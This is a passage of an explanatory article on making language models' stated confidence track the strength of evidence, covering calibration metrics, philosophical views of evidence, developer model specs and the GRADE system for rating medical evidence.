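# Teaching language models to match their stated confidence to the strength of the evidence

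## What confidence, calibration and strength of evidence mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants built on such models answer medical, scientific and practical questions. Each answer has a stated confidence, which is the degree of certainty expressed or implied by a number, a hedge such as "probably", or a flat statement. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly tried to make stated confidence informative, mostly by comparing it with whether the answers are correct. Another aim is to match it to the strength of the evidence behind each claim.

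Suppose someone asks an assistant how to lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to blocked arteries. The assistant replies that statins lower it, and that a single serving of about four Brazil nuts lowers it for up to a month. Both statements are short and unhedged. The evidence for the first includes 22 randomized trials comparing a statin with a control in 134,537 participants, and every trial showed a reduction in LDL cholesterol. *Lack of Effect of Lowering LDL Cholesterol on Cancer* (2012), a pooled analysis by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, put the average difference after one year at 1.08 mmol/L, from a starting level of 3.70.

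The statement about Brazil nuts comes from one study of ten healthy volunteers. In *A Single Consumption of High Amounts of the Brazil Nuts*, Colpo, Vilanova and colleagues (2013) gave each volunteer 0, 5, 20 and 50 grams of nuts on separate occasions and took blood samples for 30 days after each. LDL cholesterol fell after the two larger servings, though, a little oddly, 20 grams had more effect than 50. The researchers asked for further work because they had so few subjects. In *Effect of Brazil Nuts on Selenium Status, Blood Lipids, and Biomarkers*, Godos, Giampieri and colleagues (2022) pooled three randomized trials of regular Brazil nut consumption and found no significant effect on LDL cholesterol. They had excluded studies of single servings, so the original claim still rests on the ten-person study.

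Someone who reads only the assistant's two sentences cannot see this difference, and people do not seem to become more cautious on their own. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, showed 2,140 US adults a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. Some versions labelled the quality of the evidence as high or low, and others had no label. People who saw the "low" label trusted the information less than people who saw no label, while the "high" label made no significant difference. The effects were small, but they suggest that people who are told nothing about the quality of the evidence respond much as if it were good.

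### Truth, probability, evidence and tone

Four properties of an answer are easy to confuse. The claim about Brazil nuts is true or false, whatever anyone thinks of it. It has some probability of being true, given present knowledge. The evidence for it is stronger or weaker depending on how many studies there are, how large they are and how well they were designed. Finally, an assistant reporting the claim sounds more or less sure of it.

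Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, use a coin flip to distinguish probability from strength of evidence. Someone flips a coin and covers it before looking. It has already landed on heads or tails, and the obvious probability of heads is one half. How far to rely on that figure depends on what the person knows about the coin, which may have two heads if it came from a trickster. They call doubt about the fact itself direct uncertainty, and doubt about the quality of the underlying knowledge indirect uncertainty. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubt about the forensic expert's competence is indirect. Medicine has formal systems for assessing indirect uncertainty, such as GRADE, which rates a body of evidence from high to very low.

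Strength of evidence also differs from truth, since a well supported claim can turn out to be false and a weakly supported one true. For a corpus of clinical claims, Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 395 once-standard medical practices that a randomized trial later overturned. The corpus labels nearly all of them as false but gives them a high evidence grade, based on their apparent support before the reversal. That grade is generous, because a practice can become standard on thin evidence, but well supported false claims do exist.

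Tone is the only one of the four that a reader observes directly. It is also the easiest to change, because an assistant can turn "lowers" into "may lower" without a new study or calculation.

### Where a model's claims and manner come from

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model trained on many sentences about statins will give a high probability to "cholesterol" after "statins lower LDL". The model therefore learns claims as tendencies to continue text in particular ways.

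The training signal does not account for the evidence behind a sentence. A model is trained to predict a line from an analysis of 22 trials in the same way as a line from a magazine article about ten volunteers, and repetition alone can make a claim more probable. The training text also includes caveats, in abstracts, reviews and guidelines, so a model can learn to associate a claim with its limits, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will state the caveat when it states the claim.

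Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and often on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This stage teaches the model to speak in a direct, helpful, fluent and often firm way. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) trace overconfident answers to biases in the training text, to the conversation so far and to this training for helpfulness. They cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

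Post-training can improve some aspects of a model's confidence while worsening others. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the models' internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less accurate as probabilities. It also made the confidence the models stated in words and numbers more accurate.

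### Three ways to obtain a confidence value

Researchers can read a confidence value from the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D where the answer goes. If B has a probability of 0.85, the model's confidence in B is 85%. This takes little extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always give. It also works poorly for free text, because each probability applies to a particular wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a claim can be phrased in twenty natural ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the claim is sound.

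Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids that problem. The researcher asks the model the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers have the same meaning. If nine out of ten match, the confidence is 90%. The method needs only the model's output, but the model has to answer each question ten times, and it can make the same mistake each time.

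Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, either as a number ("90%") or a label ("fairly confident"). It takes little compute, works with any assistant, and is the only one of these measures that an ordinary user can get by asking.

The confidence number a model states is often the least reliable measure of its confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested nine models from 2024 on some 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The models typically stated confidence above 80 out of 100, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did in all nine models. Terranova and colleagues found a similar order in multiple-choice questions across seven languages. Token probabilities matched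 the models' accuracy best, followed by agreement among samples, hedging words, and stated numbers.

The confidence a model states also depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. The three measures barely correlated. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two in three, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

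### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. If a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets eight right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gets only five right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers are too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about three times in ten. Real tests therefore use hundreds or thousands of answers.

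Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the mismatch between confidence and accuracy over a whole test. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins. For one measure in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

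AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well a model gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation between correct and incorrect answers, and 1 means complete separation.

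A perfectly calibrated model can still have no discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Suppose ten health claims have strong support and nine of them are true, while ten others have weak support and five of them are true. Overall, fourteen of the twenty claims, or 70%, are true. The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to them.

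| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% if support is strong, 50% if weak | 0 | 0.74 |
| 100% if the claim is true, 0% if false | 0 | 1.00 |

All three rows are perfectly calibrated. With 70% everywhere, the statin claim and the Brazil nut claim would look the same to the reader. Only the row with 90% and 50% shows which claims have good support. The last row has the best AUROC because it separates true claims from false ones without error, but it gives 100% to five claims with weak support as well as nine with strong support. A test that compares confidence only with correctness would rank this row first, even though its confidence levels don't show how strong the evidence is.

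Some real models behave much like the constant model. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found that verbalized confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068). But the verbalized values, once rescaled, stayed close to the average accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as agreement did. Wang and colleagues found values clustered at the high end of the scale in three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics questions. On science questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports no correlation between verbalized scores and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, and a slight improvement in reasoning models.

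### Early history

Before 2022, research on the calibration of language models relied on token probabilities. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own answers to arithmetic questions, which they believed no one had done before. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They set the target confidence for each answer to GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledged that this would make the target too low for an easy problem within a hard type.

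They then tested the model on different problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (lower is better), compared with 34.1 for giving the same confidence for every question. The model was still underconfident, because it got far more of these questions right than it had in training. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, compared with 15.3 for the constant confidence, and GPT-3's untrained token probabilities did better than both, at 10.4. This first demonstration showed that a model could learn to state a useful level of confidence, but that the skill carried over unevenly to new material.

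Other researchers soon found that they could get usable probabilities without special training by asking for them in the prompt, though these tended to be too high. Ulmer and colleagues counted 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty from 2022 onwards. By July 2026 the better commercial models had improved considerably. In *ConfidenceBench*, Ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated probabilities by squared error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, compared with 0.105 for the single human volunteer. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

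Those scores compare confidence with whether the answers are correct. Tayebi Arasteh instead asked 22 openly available models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to assign clinical claims one of four grades for the strength of their evidence. The models' stated grades were no more accurate than chance.

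## Deciding what stated confidence should track

Before testing or training an assistant's stated confidence, developers have to choose what it should measure. The main candidates are the chance that the answer is correct, the strength of the evidence for it, the level of agreement among experts, and the model's internal uncertainty. The choice hardly matters for the claim that statins lower LDL cholesterol, because all four point to high confidence. It matters much more for the Brazil nut claim, which rests on one study of ten people. Few experts have had reason to take a position on that claim, yet a model trained on dozens of magazine articles repeating it might still have low internal uncertainty about it.

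### The case for each target

Most research on calibration assumes that stated confidence should track the chance of being correct. Researchers can check this against an answer key, and users can act on it. For example, someone who learns that a cheap supplement has a 30% chance of working can weigh that against the price. But many research claims have no answer key. To write one for the Brazil nut claim, someone would have to read and judge the studies, so the test would measure agreement with that person's reading of the evidence.

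David Hume made the case for tracking the evidence itself in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". As a rough measure of the stronger side's force, he subtracted the smaller number of observations from the larger. He thought a hundred observations against fifty leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance.

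In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford argues that it is morally wrong to believe something without enough evidence. He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them without an inspection, and sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford holds the man guilty, and thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief. By that standard, stating the Brazil nut claim without qualification is wrong even if a large trial later confirms it.

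In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James replied to Clifford that we want to gain truths as well as avoid errors, and that a person who cares only about avoiding errors will miss many truths. James was writing about religious belief, but his point is general. An assistant that hedges everything likewise avoids errors but fails to state truths it could have stated.

Expert agreement is an attractive basis for stated confidence because specialists have already weighed the evidence, including things that rarely reach print, such as which laboratories do careful work. It can also be measured. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) rated 11,944 abstracts. About a third took a position on whether humans were causing global warming, and 97% of those agreed that they were. But experts can all be wrong.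 The 395 medical practices in Tayebi Arasteh's corpus were all once standard. Experts can also copy each other. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a follower who would accept whatever a guru said, true or false, adds nothing to the guru's own word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses evidence and agreement separately and bases its confidence ratings on both.

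A developer might ask only that the assistant report its internal uncertainty faithfully. Honesty seems to require this, and researchers can test it by comparing the model's words with its token probabilities or with the agreement among its samples. This target also separates two faults that need different fixes, since a model may be wrongly sure of something or may sound surer than it is. Internal uncertainty is a weak final target, though. If repetition in the training text has made a model sure of the Brazil nut claim, a faithful report passes that unjustified confidence on to the reader.

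### How much evidence there is, and which way it points

"Strength of evidence" covers at least two things, and John Maynard Keynes was among the first to distinguish them. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he observed that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always increases what he called the weight of the argument, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the judgement about the first urn has more weight. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important the idea was.

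Suppose one treatment has helped 70 of 100 patients and another has helped 7 of 10. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a common way to represent uncertainty about a success rate, where *a* and *b* act as counts of successes and failures. The probability that the next patient benefits is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each new success adds one to *a*, and each new failure adds one to *b*. If we ignore any opinion held before the first patient, the two records give Beta(70, 30) and Beta(7, 3).

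| Record so far | Chance that the next patient benefits | The same chance after five more failures | Chance, before those failures, that the treatment helps more than half of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.70 | 0.667 | above 0.999 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.70 | 0.467 | 0.91 |

Both treatments start with a success rate of 70%, the first from 70 successes in 100 uses and the second from 7 in 10. After five failures in a row, the first rate barely changes, to 70/105 (about 67%), while the second falls to 7/15 (about 47%), and a doctor who wanted better than even odds would stop using the second treatment. Five failures in a row are unlikely in both cases, with a probability of about 0.3% for the first treatment and 1% for the second. Still, an assistant that gave "70%" for both would leave out how far each figure might move.

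In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence*, the philosopher James Joyce (2005) distinguishes the balance, weight and specificity of evidence. The balance is how strongly the evidence favours one side, and it is reflected in the probability itself. The weight is reflected mainly in how stable that probability is when new data arrive. The specificity is how well the evidence discriminates between the possible answers. When evidence is unspecific, Joyce thinks a single probability is too precise and a set of probabilities better represents a reasonable person's opinion.

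A single probability can sometimes reflect weight. The last column of the table concerns a general claim, that the treatment helps most patients, and the probability is higher for the longer record. Most research claims are general in this way. But the probability also depends on things other than weight. A record of 57 successes and 43 failures gives about 0.92 for the same claim, so a reader who sees a figure in the low nineties cannot tell whether it comes from a striking result in ten patients or a marginal result in a hundred.

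### When repetition is evidence

Some claims appear far more often than others in a model's training text. This repetition is sometimes evidence for a claim, depending on where the repeated reports came from.

The usual measure of a report's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If a magazine would print a certain health claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, the ratio is 3. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, after reading the report. If five such magazines investigated the claim independently and all printed it, the odds triple five times and reach 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996. If four of them merely copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Counting the copies as further evidence would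 be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

Hume's rule of subtracting the smaller number of reports from the larger is exactly right when the reports are independent and equally strong. If each report in favour triples the odds and each report against divides them by three, seven for and two against leave the same odds as five for and none against. The rule fails when reports share a source, because it counts each copy as separate evidence.

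Readers seldom know whether reports are independent, and even a small chance of copying can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the last four of the same five magazines simply followed the first. If the claim is true, the probability that all five print it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.130. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.020. The ratio is now about 6.4 instead of 243, which raises a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.86. With a 50% chance of copying, the result is 0.77, barely above what one magazine gives. Five independent checks would rarely all go wrong in the same way, so if the claim is false, copying is by far the most likely explanation for the agreement.

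Repetition of a claim can be some evidence that it is true if the people who copy it are selective. An editor who reprints only claims that a specialist has reviewed adds a check, and a claim that stays in textbooks for decades has usually been examined by people with a motive to attack it. But a model in training receives the text without a reliable record of who checked what. The number of independent origins is therefore a much better quantity for developers to track than the number of times a claim appears.

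### Objections to tracking the evidence

Some claims that nobody has studied are nearly certain. No trial has tested whether Brazil nuts change people's eye colour, but an assistant should still say without hedging that they do not. Doctors make the same point about parachutes, which nobody needs a randomized trial to recommend. These examples show that confidence should not depend only on the number of studies. They are a weaker objection to matching confidence to evidence more broadly, since we know a lot about how pigment forms in the eye and have seen many people eat nuts without their eyes changing colour.

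Counting background knowledge as evidence has a drawback, because it lets in arguments from mechanism, which can sound stronger than they are. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found more deaths among patients taking two of these drugs than among those taking a placebo. Background knowledge should still count, but a developer who allows it also has to decide how much is enough, and that is harder to check than a list of trials.

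Another objection is that users may want only a probability. Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person who must decide once, now, and without further information needs only the probabilities of the outcomes and their values to her, so the two treatments with a 0.70 chance of helping the next patient are equally good bets. Most people do not behave quite like that. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes people who would rather bet on an urn with known proportions than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour they are betting on. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether that preference is reasonable.

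The claim that weight matters is much less controversial when the person can wait. Someone considering the treatment tested on ten patients has good reason to ask for more data first, because a few more cases could change her mind, whereas they probably would not if it had been tested on a hundred. Users who bring questions to an assistant can often read further, see a doctor, or put off the decision. So the objection seems right for a bet on tonight's weather and mostly wrong for a decision about taking a supplement for years.

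An assistant that grades evidence will sometimes disagree with a health agency, and it must then either contradict the agency or repeat a statement that its own assessment does not support. Deferring to the agency can mean repeating an error. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public flatly that COVID-19 was not airborne, a claim that specialists in airborne particles disputed and the organization later abandoned. But an agency can consult committees of specialists, while the 22 models that Tayebi Arasteh tested did no better than chance when asked to grade clinical evidence. A widely used assistant that overruled agencies on the basis of such grades would repeat the same mistakes to a great many people.

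Part of the conflict goes away because official recommendations depend on more than evidence. The United States has recommended chickenpox vaccination for all children since the 1990s, while the United Kingdom began offering it routinely only in 2026, after years of concern about cost and a possible rise in shingles among adults. Both countries had access to much the same trials. An assistant can accurately report each country's recommendation and describe the evidence separately, without declaring either country wrong. This approach does not work when studies contradict an agency's purely factual statement, so the developer has to choose a policy for those cases.

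### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two leading developers have published instructions that bear on the choice. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version of its instructions, the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026 and reorganized around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

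In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave models a rule of thumb: express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. This mattered more the less certain the model was and the more harm a wrong answer might cause. By default, the model was to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "if my sources are correct", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. These instructions were all guidelines, the weakest level of instruction in the document, which a model could set aside based on context alone.

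OpenAI listed several causes of uncertainty: limits to the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, doubt about what the user wants, questions that no one can settle, and predictions about the future. Thin research does not fit neatly under any of these. A model may know the Brazil nut study and understand the question perfectly, but still have only ten volunteers to go on. The rule of thumb would cover this case, since the size of the study ought to affect what a reader does. A separate instruction against lying might also cover it, because it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. But a model would have to work out for itself that these instructions apply to thin research.

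OpenAI also ranked the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The company added that this was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that models should reduce it where they could by reasoning and using tools. Because the ranking is based on correctness, a flat statement of a poorly supported claim ranks first if the claim happens to be true. Clifford would have objected to this, but James might have been more sympathetic, since the ranking gives credit for truths gained as well as errors avoided. The ranking also doesn't specify how much better each result is than the next, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge.

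Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which relies more on character and judgement than on rules. In the January 2026 version, the company asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even when people do not want to hear it. It should reserve its reticence for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or because the evidence is truly ambiguous. An earlier text, which Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.5 and which became public in late 2025, was more specific. Claude was to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this meant disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it had.

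That earlier sentence from Anthropic contains two of the targets. Evidence should determine how confident Claude is, and Claude should report that confidence faithfully. If Claude's confidence doesn't match the evidence, reporting it faithfully will misstate the strength of the evidence, and the sentence leaves open which requirement should take priority.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests to measure how closely models follow it.

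### One number or two reports

A developer can have the assistant combine everything into one probability, or have it report separately how likely the claim is to be true and how good the evidence is. The two reports correspond roughly to what van der Bles and colleagues call direct and indirect uncertainty.

A single probability is short, and researchers can score it against outcomes without first agreeing on how to grade studies. It also suits the many questions that have no body of research behind them, such as the product of two large numbers or the date of a battle, where the chance of a mistake is nearly all there is to report. Reporting both a probability and the strength of the evidence can confuse people. Readers unfamiliar with the distinction may think "very likely true, on weak evidence" is a contradiction, and some readers will probably remember only half of it.

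For claims about research, the case for two reports seems stronger. An assistant can sensibly say "Almost certainly true, though nobody has studied it directly" about Brazil nuts and eye colour, and no single number can express that. A separate account of the evidence also helps the user judge whether it is worth waiting for more. She can check whether there really was only one study with ten volunteers, but she can do very little with a bare 30%. When an agency and the studies disagree, the assistant can show where. There is some evidence that readers would use the second report, since the "low quality" label in the experiment by Schneider and colleagues reduced trust, though only slightly.

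Stating a range of probabilities is a possible compromise, and close to what Joyce recommends for unspecific evidence. For the two treatments, a range with a 95% chance of containing the true success rate would run from about 0.6 to 0.8 for the long record and from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the short one. The ranges show the difference in weight concisely, but they reflect only the uncertainty that comes from small samples. If the 100 patients had all volunteered because they already felt better, the narrow range would be misleading, and the user would need to know how the researchers had chosen them.

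## Grading a body of evidence with GRADE

An assistant that reports how good the evidence is needs a scale, and developers who want to train or test it need claims already graded on that scale. The most widely used scale is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which comes from medicine. It began in 2000 as a collaboration of methodologists and guideline writers, and over 100 organizations now use it, including the World Health Organization. Raters give each body of evidence one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low.

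### The procedure

A rater first has to state the claim exactly, because a GRADE level applies to one outcome of one comparison. "Statins lower LDL cholesterol more than a placebo does" can have a level, but "Statins are good for you" can't because it doesn't specify an outcome or a comparison. Claims about heart attacks or muscle pain get separate levels, which may differ because the trials may have measured some outcomes better than others. When a treatment needs one overall level, reviewers usually take the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice.

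The rater then gathers the studies of that outcome, normally through a systematic review, and pools their results. The rating starts at high for randomized trials and at low for observational studies, in which nobody assigned the treatment at random, so the treated people may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure. In both cases, the rater considers five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one or two levels each.

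| Reason to rate down | What the rater checks |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies have pushed the results one way, for instance because many patients dropped out? |
| Imprecision | Is the range of effects that fit the data wide enough to allow a different conclusion? |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree by more than chance would explain? |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the claim? |
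| Publication bias | Have studies with disappointing results probably gone unpublished? |

Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, researchers did not publish 22 and published 11 as positive.

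*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* also lists three reasons to raise the level, which apply mainly to observational studies: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and unmeasured differences that would have made the effect look smaller than it is. The last applies when, for example, the patients who received a drug were already sicker and still did better. For large effects, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues suggest raising the level one step if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two steps if it changes the risk fivefold. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who sleep on their backs, which justifies one step.

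Dose-response patterns need more care because a third factor can produce them. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The final level describes how far to trust the estimated effect. A high rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. A moderate rating means they think it is probably close but could be substantially different. A low rating means they have limited confidence in the estimate and think the true effect may well be substantially different from it. A very low rating means they think the true effect is likely to be substantially different. In more recent guidance, the levels instead describe confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, such as zero, or within a stated range.

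The Brazil nut claim shows how far evidence can fall from its starting level. Colpo and colleagues gave volunteers the servings in random order, so the evidence starts at high. But under a GRADE rule of thumb for measurements such as cholesterol, imprecision is a concern with fewer than about 800 participants, and this study had ten. A sample that small justifies lowering the rating two levels, to low. A rater who suspected that similar small studies had gone unpublished could lower it to very low.

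GRADE keeps certainty separate from the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value and sometimes cost. High or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, and lower certainty a conditional one, according to *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE*, a summary by the health information network HIFA (2025). But guideline panels may strongly recommend vitamin K for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin and is bleeding into the brain, despite weak evidence, because doing nothing could be fatal. They may also decline to recommend a drug that certainly works but helps very little. A developer who takes labels from a guideline should therefore copy the certainty of the evidence, not the strength of the recommendation.

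### A worked example: corticosteroids for pneumonia

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater judges imprecision, using the mortality result from *Corticosteroids for pneumonia*, a 2017 systematic review by Stern and colleagues published by Cochrane. In the pooled randomized trials, there were 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with corticosteroids than without them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 52 fewer deaths to 6 fewer. A rater might reason as follows.

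**Starting level.** The studies are randomized trials, so the evidence starts at high.

**Risk of bias.** Knowing who received the drug can hardly affect whether a researcher records a patient as dead, but it might affect how doctors treat the patient in other ways. The rater has to check each trial for such bias and see how much the weaker trials contribute to the result. The judgment can differ for another outcome of the same treatment. In a separate review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in the sounder trials and 4.4 days in the weaker ones. The reviewers used only the sounder trials and did not lower the level. Suppose the rater finds no serious problem for deaths.

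**Inconsistency.** Stern and colleagues found that corticosteroids multiplied the risk of death by 0.58 in adults with severe pneumonia and by 0.95 in those with milder disease. The two results are compatible because the confidence interval for the second runs from 0.45 to 2.00, which includes 0.58, so the level stays the same.

There is no need to lower the level for **indirectness** here, because the trials tested the right drugs in patients with the right disease. A rater might lower it if the claim were about people treated at home.

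Small trials funded by a manufacturer would be a warning sign of publication bias. Corticosteroids are old and cheap, so companies have little reason to hide results, and the rater would probably not lower the certainty level unless the pattern of results looked suspicious.

The decision about **imprecision** depends on the wording of the claim. To support "Corticosteroids reduce deaths", the effect only has to be above zero, but to support "Corticosteroids reduce deaths by an important amount", it has to reach the minimal important difference, the smallest effect that patients would care about. The table shows the result for three thresholds.

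| Claimed reduction in deaths per 1,000 | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Final level | Probability, from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | No | High | 99% |
| More than 5 | No | High | 98% |
| More than 10 | Yes | Moderate | 95% |

The levels follow the rules of Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues. The probabilities are rough calculations from the confidence interval, assuming a normal distribution and no earlier opinion about the drugs. Raising the threshold from 5 deaths to 10 lowers the probability only from 98% to 95%, but it lowers the rating by a whole level. Stern and colleagues themselves rated the evidence on deaths in severe pneumonia as moderate.

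### The 2025 simplification

The rules for imprecision in this example come from Core GRADE, a series of seven papers that the *BMJ* published in 2025. Guyatt (2025) explains in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that two decades of separate papers had left users with guidance that was poorly organized and partly out of date. Core GRADE covers only comparisons of one treatment with another or with no treatment. People who helped develop GRADE wrote it, but the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it.

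Raters using Core GRADE consider only two kinds of threshold, zero and the minimal important difference, and no longer have to separate small, moderate and large effects. They class each study as having a low or high risk of bias, and normally rate down if the high-risk studies carry most of the weight, with suggested cut-offs of 55% or 65%. They describe publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

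Observational studies always start at low certainty in Core GRADE. Official GRADE guidance also lets them start at high if the rater uses ROBINS-I, a demanding questionnaire about bias, though the final level should be the same. Core GRADE also omits one of the three reasons for rating up, the one about unmeasured differences.

GRADE makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. The study had no comparison group, but the evidence counts as high certainty because hardly anyone has these problems in a given month without the procedure. Philosophers and methodologists disagree about whether study type deserves such a large role.

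Even the simplified version leaves a lot to judgement. In the questions and answers on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, a reviewer describes a single trial with very few events that GRADE seemed to rate too highly. Guyatt replied that if the level seemed too high to an informed rater, the rater had misapplied GRADE, because the levels should reflect raters' considered overall judgement. He suggested going down by as many as three levels for imprecision if necessary. This is sensible advice for a reviewer, but a program that follows the flow charts will sometimes produce labels that experienced raters would reject.

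### How far raters agree

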